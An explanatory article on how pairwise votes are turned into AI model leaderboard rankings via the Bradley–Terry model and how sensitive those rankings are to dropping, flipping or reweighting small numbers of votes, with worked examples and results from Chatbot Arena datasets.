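# How robust are model rankings to changes in the weights of raters and comparisons?

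## How do pairwise votes become a ranking, and what is being weighted?

A preference leaderboard is a ranking of AI models computed from votes. In each vote, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better or declares a tie. The rater is usually a person but may be a language model (an LLM judge). A statistical procedure then turns the votes into one score per model, and the scores determine the ranking. The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, a public voting site that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Developers also collect such votes to train reward models, which score single responses and supply the training signal for a chatbot.

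The order on a leaderboard depends on what raters preferred and how much each vote counts. If every vote counts equally, a person who votes a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of a person who votes once. Other weightings are about as easy to defend, and switching between them can reverse the order of two models with close scores. The less a ranking changes under different weightings, the more robust it is. Judging this requires knowing how scores are calculated from votes and where weights can enter the calculation.

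### From a prompt to a table of wins

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena* how visitors vote on the site. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side with the names hidden. The visitor votes for one answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until they can choose a winner. The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, visitors may vote as often as they like, and the site draws new models after every vote.

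Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, write each vote as three items: the first model, the second model, and the outcome (win, loss or tie). The basic calculation ignores the prompt and the rater's identity. Adding up the records gives a table of how often each model beat each other model. In January 2024, Chiang and colleagues counted 243,329 votes by 90,051 users on 50 models. Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, and the site deliberately sent more votes to pairs of similar strength, where the outcome was less certain.

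### The Bradley–Terry model

A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The usual correction is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one competitor beats another. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again independently in 1952. Each competitor i has a score θᵢ, and

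P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Two models with equal scores each have a probability of one half of beating the other. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, and a leaderboard has to fix one model's score. Chatbot Arena set Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to 1,114.

The fit is by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores under which the recorded votes are most probable. Let vote n have weight wₙ, let pₙ be the formula's probability that the first model wins, and let yₙ be 1 if it did win and 0 if it lost. The fitted scores maximize

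Σₙ wₙ [ yₙ log pₙ + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − pₙ) ].

With every wₙ equal to 1 this is the ordinary fit, and setting one wₙ to 0 removes that vote.

The formula does not account for ties. According to Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena handled them by counting a win as two wins and a tie as one win plus one loss. This gives each vote the same total weight and is equivalent to setting yₙ to one half for a tie. The *Bradley-Terry* function in Evalica, a software toolkit for ranking, uses the same ratio by default (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie). Chatbot Arena also suggested discarding ties. Counting a tie as half a win pulls the two scores together, while discarding it means that only decisive votes determine the gap. Other statistical models give a tie its own probability; *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists those of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson. *Drawing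 Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a draw between two answers means the same thing as a draw between two chess players.

Leaderboards then stretch the scores to a scale familiar from chess, the Elo scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The displayed score is (400 / ln 10) × θ plus a constant, or about 174 × θ plus a constant. (Huang and colleagues print the multiplier as 400, which gives the 10-to-1 reading only if θ is on a base-10 logarithmic scale.) A gap of D points converts to a win probability of

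1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The differences in score between places on a leaderboard are uneven. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the site's leaderboards, includes a sample table computed from votes that the site released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 1124.07 points and OpenAI's o3 is fourth with 1079.39. That gap of 44.68 points gives Gemini a 56.4% probability of beating o3, so raters would prefer o3 in about 44 of 100 contests between them. o3 leads the fifth-placed model, a version of GPT-4o, by only 1.25 points, which gives it a win probability of 50.2%.

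### What the fitted scores have to satisfy

A short calculation shows what the procedure actually balances. Raise the score of model i by a tiny amount. In a contest between i and j, log pᵢⱼ goes up at the rate 1 − pᵢⱼ and log(1 − pᵢⱼ) goes down at the rate pᵢⱼ. If y is the result for model i, the vote's contribution to the likelihood therefore changes at the rate

y(1 − pᵢⱼ) − (1 − y)pᵢⱼ = y − pᵢⱼ,

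the actual result minus the expected one. At the maximum these contributions cancel for each model. Grouping the votes by opponent gives

Σⱼ nᵢⱼ (fᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ) = 0 for every model i,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j, fᵢⱼ is the share of them that i won (a tie being half a win), and pᵢⱼ is the fitted probability. If the votes have unequal weights, nᵢⱼ is the total weight of the pair and fᵢⱼ the weighted share. Hamilton and colleagues call this the retrodictive criterion: given the matches it played, each competitor's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won.

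The condition constrains sums, so the fitted probability for any particular pair can still be wrong. A model can do better than expected against one opponent and worse than expected against another, as long as the differences cancel out in the sum. Some misfit of this kind is nearly unavoidable because, as Fang and colleagues point out, n competitors have n(n − 1)/2 separate win probabilities, and the Bradley–Terry model describes them with only n − 1 free scores. For 50 models, that means 49 scores to describe 1,225 probabilities.

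If the Bradley–Terry formula described the raters exactly, every bracketed term would be zero apart from chance, and the number of comparisons for each pair would make little difference to the scores. Where the formula is wrong, the scores are a compromise among pairs, and pairs with more comparisons (larger nᵢⱼ) have more influence on them.

The fit also needs enough links between the models. Hamilton and colleagues give Lester Ford's condition that, however the models are split into two groups, at least one model in each group must have beaten a model in the other. Otherwise, some scores diverge to infinity.

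### Borda counts and Condorcet winners

Voting theory has two older notions of a winner that help in reading a table of wins. The Borda count of a model, in the sense that suits pairwise data, is its average share of wins against all the others. A Condorcet winner is a model that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority. Take three invented models and suppose that each pair has the same number of votes:

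| Model | Share won against A | Share won against B | Share won against C | Borda count | Bradley–Terry score (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 138 |
| B | 45% | – | 90% | 67.5% | 201 |
| C | 45% | 10% | – | 27.5% | 0 |

A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C, each by a narrow majority. B has the highest Borda count because it beats C by a wide margin. Some tables have no Condorcet winner. In a cycle like rock–paper–scissors, for example, every option loses to another.

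The Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, 63 points ahead of A, although A won 55% of the votes between them. The fitted probability that A beats B is 41%, so A's observed share is 14 percentage points higher than the fit. Against C, A's share is 14 points lower, at 55% compared with a fitted 69%. The two differences cancel, so the condition holds. The fit gives the same order as the Borda count, as it must when all pairs have equal numbers of comparisons. Those numbers then cancel out of the condition, and each model's fitted probabilities must add up to the sum of its observed win shares. A model with a higher score has a larger sum of fitted probabilities, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by total win share.

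The unweighted fit can also change if the site compares A with B more often than it compares the other pairs, even if all the percentages stay the same. Once the A–B pair has more than three and a half times as many votes as each of the others, the fit puts A first.

### Where weights enter

Each vote has a single weight in the likelihood, but a leaderboard can set that weight based on the vote itself, the rater who cast it, the pair of models, or the prompt. Arena has used most of these approaches.

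The simplest way to weight votes is to decide which ones to keep. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a public log of changes to the method, describes a filter that discards conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name. The filter removes less than 4% of votes. In July 2026, Arena also recomputed the scores of one model, Claude Fable 5, on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, which amounts to giving earlier votes a weight of 0. A vote's influence is how far a score gap moves per unit change in that vote's weight, and it is the basic quantity in measuring sensitivity.

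Weighting by rater is less visible, because giving every vote equal weight doesn't look like a choice, yet it weights raters by how many votes they cast. The figures in Chiang and colleagues' paper work out to an average of 2.7 votes per user, but individual users can cast far more. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes are the first in their session and that the longest session has 118 votes, all of which count toward the scores. Dividing the weight of each vote by the number of votes its rater cast would give every person the same total weight. The choice matters more for the data behind reward models. Chiang and colleagues list Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset with 338,704 conversations from 143 users, nearly 2,400 per person. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, which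 amounts to giving each rater a weight of either 1 or 0.

For pairs of models, the 2024 paper proposed dividing each vote by the probability with which the site had chosen that pair. A vote on a pair shown ten times as often then gets a tenth of the weight, so the ranking estimates what would happen if all pairs met equally often. The likelihood that Huang and colleagues give for Chatbot Arena does not include this factor. According to its log, Arena introduced its present scheme on 23 July 2025, reweighting battles inversely to how frequently they appear because new and retired models have fewer votes than the rest. The log also notes that the reweighted scores vary more, so their confidence intervals are wider and more models tie.

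Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, claims that reweighting keeps the scores "unbiased" however the site sets its sampling probabilities. That claim is fair if the target gives every pair of models equal weight. In the example with three models, reweighting would restore B to first place regardless of the number of A–B votes. But equal weight is the wrong target for someone choosing between the two best models, who has little interest in how thoroughly each of them beats the fortieth. Reweighting also can't help where two models were never compared directly, as with a retired model and its successor's successor, because there are no votes between them to reweight.

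Prompts have weights too, if only because popular ones are submitted many times. Since July 2025, Arena has counted how often each distinct prompt occurs, treated the top 0.5% as high-frequency, and kept a limited number of votes for each of those. This removes about 10% of all votes. Category leaderboards also change the weights of prompts, but more crudely. A coding ranking gives weight 0 to every prompt that is not about code, and Arena's "Expert" ranking, introduced in November 2025, is based on 5.5% of prompts.

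### How Arena adjusts the scores and reports the ranks

Some corrections change the formula and leave the weights alone. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced "style control". It adds to the score difference a term for differences in the length of the two answers and in their use of headings, bold type and lists:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ + β·z)),

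where z holds the style differences and the fit estimates β from the same votes. The scores then describe a contest between answers of equal length and formatting. That contest may be rare in practice, and the adjustment moved the ranking noticeably: Arena reported that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In August 2025, having noticed that style affects search answers differently, Arena set its Search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default.

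In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to its fit for text, vision, search and document tasks. It had been turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same organization as the model that had produced the earlier turns of the chat. The fit now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

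Each leaderboard row shows a rank and a "rank spread". Arena defines the rank as the model's place by score, with no ties allowed. The spread comes from the confidence intervals around the scores:

- best possible rank = 1 + the number of models whose interval lies entirely above this model's interval;
- worst possible rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

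Under these rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rank spread of 1 to 1 among the ten models in the July 2025 sample, because no other model's interval overlaps with its own. The spread for o3, in fourth place, is 2 to 9. The site used to show only each model's best possible rank. LMArena acknowledged that this favoured models with wide intervals, such as new models with few votes.

### What voting theory takes for granted

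Results about Borda counts and Condorcet winners come from voting theory, but preference data resemble an election only loosely. The theory usually assumes that each voter ranks all the candidates once. Its probabilistic results, such as Condorcet's jury theorem on the reliability of majorities, also assume that voters judge independently, although the voting rules themselves do not require independence.

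| Classical assumption | What a preference dataset contains |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of alternatives | A list of models that changes from week to week |
| One ballot per voter | Any number of votes per rater, from one to over a hundred in a session |
| A complete ranking on each ballot | A choice between two models |
| The same question for everybody | A prompt of the rater's own, different in most votes |
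| Often, independent voters | Repeated votes by one person, sometimes within one conversation |

The gap on the first line is wide. The dates in Arena's log show that it added models to at least one leaderboard on 18 of the 30 days of September 2026. How new models affect the old models' places is a separate problem. The third line means that no voter's full ranking is ever recorded. A user who votes three times judges at most three of the 1,225 possible pairs of 50 models, so the table of wins combines votes from people who mostly judged different pairs. Votes within a session are not fully independent, because the site carries context forward. LMArena explains that after a tie, each newly drawn model receives the previous answer on its side as part of the conversation. The next vote therefore partly reflects the earlier answers.

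Fang and colleagues note that the usual analysis also assumes that the choice of which competitors to compare is unrelated to their strengths. Chatbot Arena's sampling rule deliberately violated this assumption by favoring close contests. Dividing each vote's weight by the probability of sampling that pair corrects for this when the probabilities are known, as they are on a platform that sets them itself.

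### Sampling error and reweighting

The confidence interval beside a score estimates only how far the score would move by chance if the site collected a new set of votes from the same kinds of people, on the same kinds of prompts, with models paired in the same way. Arena used to compute these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing votes at random from the dataset (allowing repeats), refitting the scores, and doing this many times. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation.

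Chiang and colleagues treat the score as a function s(P) of a distribution P over pairs of models and outcomes, with all pairs equally likely by default. The confidence interval for s(P) remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, provided that the variance is estimated with the sandwich estimator, which does not assume the formula is correct. Reweighting the raters, pairs or prompts replaces P with another distribution Q, and s(Q) can lie far outside a correctly calculated interval for s(P).

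More votes reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. With a million independent votes on each pair in the three-model example, the interval around B's 63-point lead would extend less than one point either way, but A would still overtake B if votes between A and B had four times the weight of votes on the other pairs. The battles added in Arena's May 2026 change brought in more votes per day and narrowed the intervals, but they also came with longer, harder prompts and more coding, so the scores now apply to a somewhat different population of questions.

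## How is sensitivity to small changes in the votes measured?

One way to measure a ranking's sensitivity is to count the fewest votes that must be removed to change the order. Suppose model A has beaten model B by 510 votes to 490. Removing 20 of A's wins produces a tie, and removing 21 puts B ahead. Switching a vote from A to B changes the margin by two votes instead of one, so 10 switches produce a tie and 11 put B ahead.

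Changing the weights of votes can also reverse the order, even if no votes are removed. If each of A's wins has a weight of 0.98 and each of B's wins has a weight of 1.02, both totals are 499.8. Lowering the first weight or raising the second any further puts B first.

Measuring this sensitivity takes only simple arithmetic when there are two models. With fifty, a single vote can change many scores at once, and nobody can tell just by looking at the votes which ones most affect the gap between the top two models.

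### Top-k robustness

Huang and colleagues call a leaderboard top-k robust at level α if dropping any set of votes that makes up at most a fraction α of the total leaves the same k models at the top, in any order. For k = 5, a swap between fifth and sixth place counts as a change, but a swap between second and third does not. The two-model example is top-1 robust at 2%, because dropping 20 votes produces a tie at worst, but it is not robust at 2.1%.

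The definition covers every possible subset of the votes, which is too many to check. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) gives the example of a dataset with 400 observations. There are more than a billion ways to remove four of them, so checking every one would take over 33 years if each analysis took one second. A leaderboard with 50,000 votes has about 2.6 × 10²¹ subsets of five.

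Huang and colleagues first reduce the problem to pairs of models. The top-k set changes only if some model outside it overtakes some model inside it. With M models, there are k(M − k) such pairs to check, or 225 for the top five of fifty. For each pair, they must then find the votes whose removal would most shrink the gap between the two models. These votes can be between any two models in the dataset, and finding them requires estimating how much each vote contributes to the gap.

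### The influence of one vote

The estimate follows from the condition that actual and expected results balance for each model. Written for all the models at once, it is

Σₙ wₙ (yₙ − pₙ) xₙ = 0,

where xₙ is a list with one entry per model: 1 for the first model in vote n, −1 for the second, and 0 for the rest. Raising the weight of vote n slightly upsets this balance by an amount proportional to (yₙ − pₙ) xₙ, and the scores have to move to restore it. How far they move depends on the matrix

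H = Σₙ wₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) xₙ xₙᵀ,

which measures how strongly the balance responds to a change in the scores. Solving for the movement gives the influence of vote n on the gap between models i and j:

ψₙ = (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ H⁻¹ xₙ (yₙ − pₙ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- eᵢ is a list with 1 in the place of model i and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying by (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ picks out the change in θᵢ − θⱼ from the changes in all the scores.
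- H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. It exists only after one model's score has a fixed value, which removes that model's row and column.
- yₙ and pₙ are, as in the fit, the recorded result (one half for a tie) and the first model's fitted probability of winning.

Dropping a vote changes its weight by −1, so it changes the gap by about −ψₙ.

In the two-model example, H is the single number 1,000 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 249.9. The influence of each win for A is 0.49/249.9, or 1/510, and the influence of each win for B is −0.51/249.9, or −1/490. The gap between the scores is ln(510/490) = 0.0400, about 7 points on the Elo scale. Dividing 0.0400 by 1/510 gives 20.4, so the formula correctly predicts that 21 of A's wins must be removed to put B ahead.

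The factor yₙ − pₙ explains why some votes matter much more than others. Suppose a leading model has a fitted 95% probability of beating a much weaker one. The factor is 0.05 if it wins and −0.95 if it loses, so one upset loss lowers its score as much as nineteen expected wins raise it. A tie with the weaker model gives −0.45, which is nearly as bad as the −0.5 from losing to a model of equal strength.

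The rest of the formula varies less among one model's votes. If other votes already determine the opponents' scores precisely, the influence of a vote on the model's score is roughly yₙ − pₙ divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over the votes that involve the model. That sum grows with the number of votes, so each vote has more influence on the score of a model with few votes than on that of a model with many.

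Huang and colleagues print the formula with an extra factor of pₙ(1 − pₙ) that the derivation does not produce. This factor would make the upset loss look less influential than a loss to an equal. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) gives the formula without it.

The fit ignores prompts and raters, so all votes with the same two models and the same result have the same influence. If an audit flags one of these votes, it could have flagged any of the others instead, so the flag is not evidence that the rater judged badly.

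### From influences to a set of votes

Broderick and colleagues define the Maximum Influence Perturbation as the largest change that dropping at most a fraction α of the data can produce. To estimate it, they assume that influences add up, so the gap after dropping a set of votes is roughly the original gap minus the sum of those votes' influences. Under this assumption, one can find the worst set by sorting the votes by influence and taking those at the top of the list. The estimated change is called the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, or AMIP.

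Huang and colleagues apply it to a leaderboard as follows:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and record the top-k set.
2. List every pair with one model inside the set and one outside, starting with the smallest gap.
3. For the first pair, compute the influence of every vote on the gap and select the αN votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead, where N is the total number of votes.
4. Drop those votes and fit the scores again, exactly. If the lower model is now ahead, stop. Otherwise, go on to the next pair.

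Checking the top place and the top five took less than three minutes on a personal computer for a dataset of about 50,000 votes.

Broderick and colleagues developed the method for economics, where the "gap" is usually the estimated effect of a policy. In one example, they applied it to a microcredit trial with about 16,500 Mexican households. The trial estimated that access to credit lowered business profits by 4.55 dollars every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. They sorted the households by influence and found that removing just one changed the estimate to a gain of 0.40 dollars.

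### What a refit can prove

The refit in step 4 matters because the approximation can be slightly off even in easy cases. In the 510 to 490 example, adding up influences predicts that switching ten votes is just enough to put B ahead, but a recount gives a tie at 500 each.

If the refit reverses the order, the dropped votes prove that the ranking is fragile, and anyone can check this by removing them and recomputing the scores. The proof does not depend on how the votes were found, so a faulty influence formula could cause Huang and colleagues to miss fragile rankings but not to label a robust ranking fragile. In all nine datasets that they tested for the top place, removing the selected votes and refitting changed the leader.

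If the refit leaves the order unchanged, some other set of votes might still reverse it. The approximation can be wrong, as in this invented example. A new model has ten votes, all against opponents of average strength whose scores are already settled. It has won eight and lost two, so its score is ln(8/2) = 1.39 above theirs. The influence of each loss is −0.8/1.6 = −0.5, so by the approximation, dropping both losses would raise the score by 1.0. But the model would then have no losses, and its fitted score would rise without limit. The approximation fails here because it uses the matrix H from the full data, but H shrinks as votes are removed.

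Oyarhoseini and colleagues reduce this error by dividing the effect of dropping a vote by 1 − hₙ, where hₙ = pₙ(1 − pₙ) xₙᵀ H⁻¹ xₙ is the vote's leverage, or how much it determines its own fitted value. In the example, hₙ is 0.1, so the corrected effect of dropping one loss is 0.56, which is closer to the true effect of 0.69. But the correction works on one vote at a time. Huang and colleagues warn about masking, in which several votes each have little effect when dropped alone but a large effect when dropped together. One remedy is to remove the most influential vote, recompute all the influences, and repeat. Huang and colleagues did not pursue this because they only needed to show that fragile rankings exist.

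Broderick and colleagues are more confident in searches that find nothing. They prove that, as α gets smaller, the bound on the approximation's error shrinks in proportion to α, whereas the bound on the change itself shrinks only in proportion to √α. They infer that the approximation would have found any small set that could reverse a result. But they concede that the constants in these bounds are too loose to be useful in practice, and Huang and colleagues cite later work on linear regression in which the approximation missed influential sets.

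The two leaderboard papers use the same 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena and equivalent treatments of ties. Huang and colleagues changed the leader by dropping two votes, while the search by Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five. This difference supports the more cautious view that any such count is an upper limit on the smallest number of dropped votes that would change the leader.

### Why more votes do not make a lead robust

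With 510 votes to 490, A's lead is well within sampling error. The natural response is to collect more votes. Suppose that a hundred times as many votes come in and A keeps its 51% share:

| | 510 to 490 | 51,000 to 49,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, in Elo-scaled points | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Standard error of the gap, in points | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Gap divided by its standard error | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Wins for A to drop before B leads | 21 (2.1%) | 2,001 (2.0%) |
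| Votes to switch before B leads | 11 (1.1%) | 1,001 (1.0%) |
| Shift in weights that levels the two | 2% | 2% |

The extra votes turn a statistically undetectable lead into a highly significant one, but they reduce only the sampling error, so the same 2% shift in weights still eliminates the lead.

Broderick and colleagues explain the difference in general terms. They summarize the spread of the influences in one number, the noise σ, defined by

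σ² = N Σₙ ψₙ².

A typical influence is about σ/N, because each vote matters less as the total grows. In the two-model example, σ is 2.00 at either size. The standard error of the gap is σ/√N, so it shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate. The largest change from dropping a fraction α of the votes is approximately σ times a factor that they call the shape, which depends on α and on how the influences are distributed, and which usually settles at a fixed value above zero as N grows. A lead is therefore

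- statistically clear (at the usual 95% level) if gap/σ is greater than 1.96/√N;
- robust to dropping a fraction α, according to the approximation, if gap/σ is greater than the shape.

Only the first threshold falls as the number of votes grows. If the influences follow a normal distribution, the shape for α = 1% is 0.0266. The two thresholds are then equal at about 5,400 votes, and above that, dropping the worst 1% of votes is the stricter test. The shape cannot exceed √(α(1 − α)), which is 0.0995 for α = 1%. In the two-model example it is only 0.0098, because all of A's wins have the same influence.

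Real studies show the same pattern. Broderick and colleagues reanalyzed a trial in Oregon that gave low-income adults access to public health insurance by lottery. The sample had about 22,000 people, and most of the estimated effects on health had p-values well below 0.01. Yet removing around 0.5% of the sample reversed the sign of most of these effects. Other results were much less sensitive. In a study of cash grants in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues had to remove 6.6% of the data to change the sign of the effect on poor households in the last period.

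Results can be this fragile even when the model is correct and the data contain no outliers. Broderick and colleagues also found the fragility in simulated data that followed their regression model exactly, whenever the effect was small relative to the noise. They conclude that when gap/σ is too small, an analyst has to ask a different question or use different data.

Losing a few votes at random is much less likely to change the leader than deleting the votes that most favor it. If 21 of the 1,000 votes disappear at random, B overtakes A only if all 21 were wins for A, which happens less than once in a million draws. Huang and colleagues dropped 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each of their nine datasets, and the leader never changed in eight of them. But confidence intervals already account for random loss, and in practice votes go missing systematically. For example, a filter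 may remove certain prompts, or some kinds of users may seldom vote. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating a result that fails their test as less applicable to populations that differ somewhat from the one sampled, rather than discarding it. The same interpretation is reasonable for leaderboards.

### Small changes to every weight

Dropping is an extreme form of reweighting, since it takes a few weights all the way to 0 and leaves the rest at 1. Leaderboards more often change many weights by a little, for example by adopting a new rule for repeated prompts. A limit on the mean squared change in the weights describes this case better:

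(1/N) Σₙ (wₙ − 1)² ≤ r².

Here r is the root-mean-square change in the weights, so r = 0.02 means that weights typically move by 2%. The first-order change in the gap is Σₙ (wₙ − 1) ψₙ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds sums of products, limits this change to at most r × σ. A lead therefore survives every reweighting of size r, to first order, if gap/σ is greater than r. The number of votes does not appear in this condition. In the two-model example, gap/σ is 0.0400/2.00 = 0.02, which is the 2% shift in the table. For any dataset with more than 9,604 votes, this test at r = 2% is stricter than the confidence interval.

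The most damaging reweighting lowers the weights of votes that favor the leader and raises the weights of votes that favor its rival, each in proportion to the vote's influence. For A and B, this gives almost exactly the weights of 0.98 and 1.02. Broderick and colleagues show that the influences always add up to zero, so raising all the weights together changes nothing.

The noise is greater on a leaderboard with more models. If M models of nearly equal strength all meet equally often, the formula for H gives σ = 2√(M − 1), which is 2 for two models and 14 for fifty. With fifty models, a 1% reweighting can therefore move the gap between two of them by up to 0.14, or 24 Elo-scaled points. This shift requires changing the weights of the votes that involve either model, which make up 8% of the total, by about 3.5% and leaving the other weights fixed.

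Worst-case dropping limits how many votes change but not how much each one changes, so it suits cases where a few votes may be careless, fake or misrecorded. The limit on r suits cases where the population of raters or prompts may not be quite the right one. The two measures' numbers aren't interchangeable. Dropping 21 votes out of 1,000 is a change of r = 14.5%, but a change of r = 2% has the same effect when it is spread across all the votes.

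### Adding and switching votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extend the method to allow changes to the data other than dropping it, and to measure effects other than a change in the top-k set.

The three changes are called Drop, Add and Flip. Drop lowers a recorded vote's weight from 1 to 0. Add takes a vote that is not in the data and raises its weight from 0 to 1, so its estimated effect is +ψ. Flip reverses a recorded result, which amounts to dropping the vote and adding its opposite. Reversing the order of A and B takes at least 21 drops, 21 added wins for B, or 11 flips.

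Flipping a vote often has more than twice the effect of dropping it. Turning a win into a loss changes yₙ − pₙ by exactly 1, however predictable the win was, while dropping the win removes only 1 − pₙ. If the leader had a 95% chance of winning, dropping the win removes 0.05, so flipping it has twenty times the effect.

The three versions of Add give the person adding votes different amounts of control. In the weakest, that person chooses only which two models are compared, and the model with the higher score always wins. This imitates honest data collection with a biased choice of pairs. This version cannot reverse the order in the 510 to 490 example, because every added vote goes to A. In the strongest version, the person also chooses the winner, as someone rigging the vote would. The intermediate version considers both possible results but multiplies the influence of each by its fitted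 probability.

The influence formula works for any quantity that varies smoothly with the scores and weights, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues use it for three objectives.

**Top-k membership.** This is the gap between a model inside the top-k set and one outside, as in Huang and colleagues' method.

**Kendall's tau** measures how well two rankings agree overall. It is the share of pairs of models they put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With 64 models there are 2,016 pairs, so swapping one neighboring pair lowers tau by about 0.001. Because tau jumps when two models swap places and stays constant otherwise, it has no useful derivative. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore replace each pair's contribution of +1 or −1 with a smooth curve, tanh((θₐ − θ_b)/T), with its sign set by the original order. The smaller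 T is, the closer the curve comes to a sudden jump.

**Confidence intervals.** For each model, they add up p(1 − p) over all its votes and use the inverse of that sum as an approximate variance for its score. For A and B, the sum is 249.9, which gives a standard error of 0.063, or 11 Elo-scaled points, as in the table. The variance depends on the weights directly as well as through the scores, so a vote's influence on it has an additional term. A site that wants a narrower interval for some model can use this influence to find the pairing that would reduce the variance most.

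They also combine the first objective with the third, counting a reversal only if, after the refit, the rising model's whole interval lies above that of the model it has overtaken. This stricter test takes more changes to meet, but the added protection fades as data accumulate, because the intervals narrow and a smaller lead is enough to separate them. In the two-model example, if B must finish ahead by at least 1.96 standard errors of the gap, a somewhat easier condition than separate intervals, a reversal at 510 to 490 takes 80 dropped wins (8% of the votes) instead of 21. At 51,000 to 49,000, it takes 2,612 (2.6%) instead of 2,001.

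### Adding up influences over a group

Influences also add up over any group of votes, such as those of one rater, one country or one type of prompt. If the weights of the votes in a group G change by Δwₙ, the gap changes by roughly

Σ Δwₙ ψₙ, summed over the votes n in G.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues use this sum, with a further correction for large changes, to estimate what happens when a site removes a model and all its votes.

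Suppose 100 of the 1,000 votes in the example come from one group of raters, who chose A 30 times and B 70 times. The group's total influence on A's lead is 30/510 − 70/490 = −0.084. Raising the weight of each of its votes by about 0.48 should therefore cancel the lead of 0.0400. The exact increase needed is 0.5, which gives each of those votes a weight of 1.5 and each model a total of 525. The group's share of the total weight then grows from 10% to 14%.

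A large group can also have almost no influence, if its votes for and against a model cancel out. This limits the effect of realistic reweighting. The limit of r × σ assumes that weights can depend on who won, with A's wins weighted less and B's more, but weighting by rater gives all of a rater's votes the same weight. Giving the group of 100 a weight of 1.5 is a change of r = 16%, about eight times the 2% that would tie the two models if the weights could depend on who won. The effect of a plausible change of weights therefore depends on whether results differ between groups of raters, prompts or pairings.

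## How few votes decide the top of real leaderboards?

Dropping 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues found this when they ran their search on seven sets of votes about AI models and, for comparison, two sets of sports results. Oyarhoseini and colleagues searched seven of the nine datasets again and also counted how many votes they had to flip to change the leader. The table starts with the ranking whose leader changed after the smallest share of votes was dropped.

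| Dataset | Votes or games | Drops that change the leader, Huang and colleagues | Share of total | Drops, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human raters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 5 | 3 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 24 | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 50 | 25 |
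| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 179 | 12 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | – | – |
| MT-bench, LLM judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | – | – |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 6 | 3 |
| MT-bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 | 46 |

Vision Arena, Webdev Arena and Search Arena are offshoots of Chatbot Arena that cover questions about images, building web pages and chatbots that can search the web, respectively. MT-bench is a fixed set of multi-turn questions, and its 58 human raters had expert-level skills and were mostly graduate students. The basketball data cover the 50 NBA teams with the most games in the league's history, and the tennis data cover ten leading male players between 2020 and 2024.

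### The two decisive votes

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview, both previews of OpenAI's GPT-4. Huang and colleagues contradict themselves about which one led before any votes were dropped, placing GPT-4-0125-preview first in one appendix and second in the next. It must have started second and moved up, because the two dropped votes were both losses for it, and removing a model's losses can only help it.

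The confusion may come from a version of the analysis that discards ties, which leaves 39,716 votes. In that version GPT-4-0125-preview leads, and dropping nine votes puts GPT-4-1106-preview ahead. If both accounts are right, the handling of ties alone determined which model came first. With ties included, GPT-4-1106-preview led even though the runner-up, GPT-4-0125-preview, had won 55% of the decisive votes between them.

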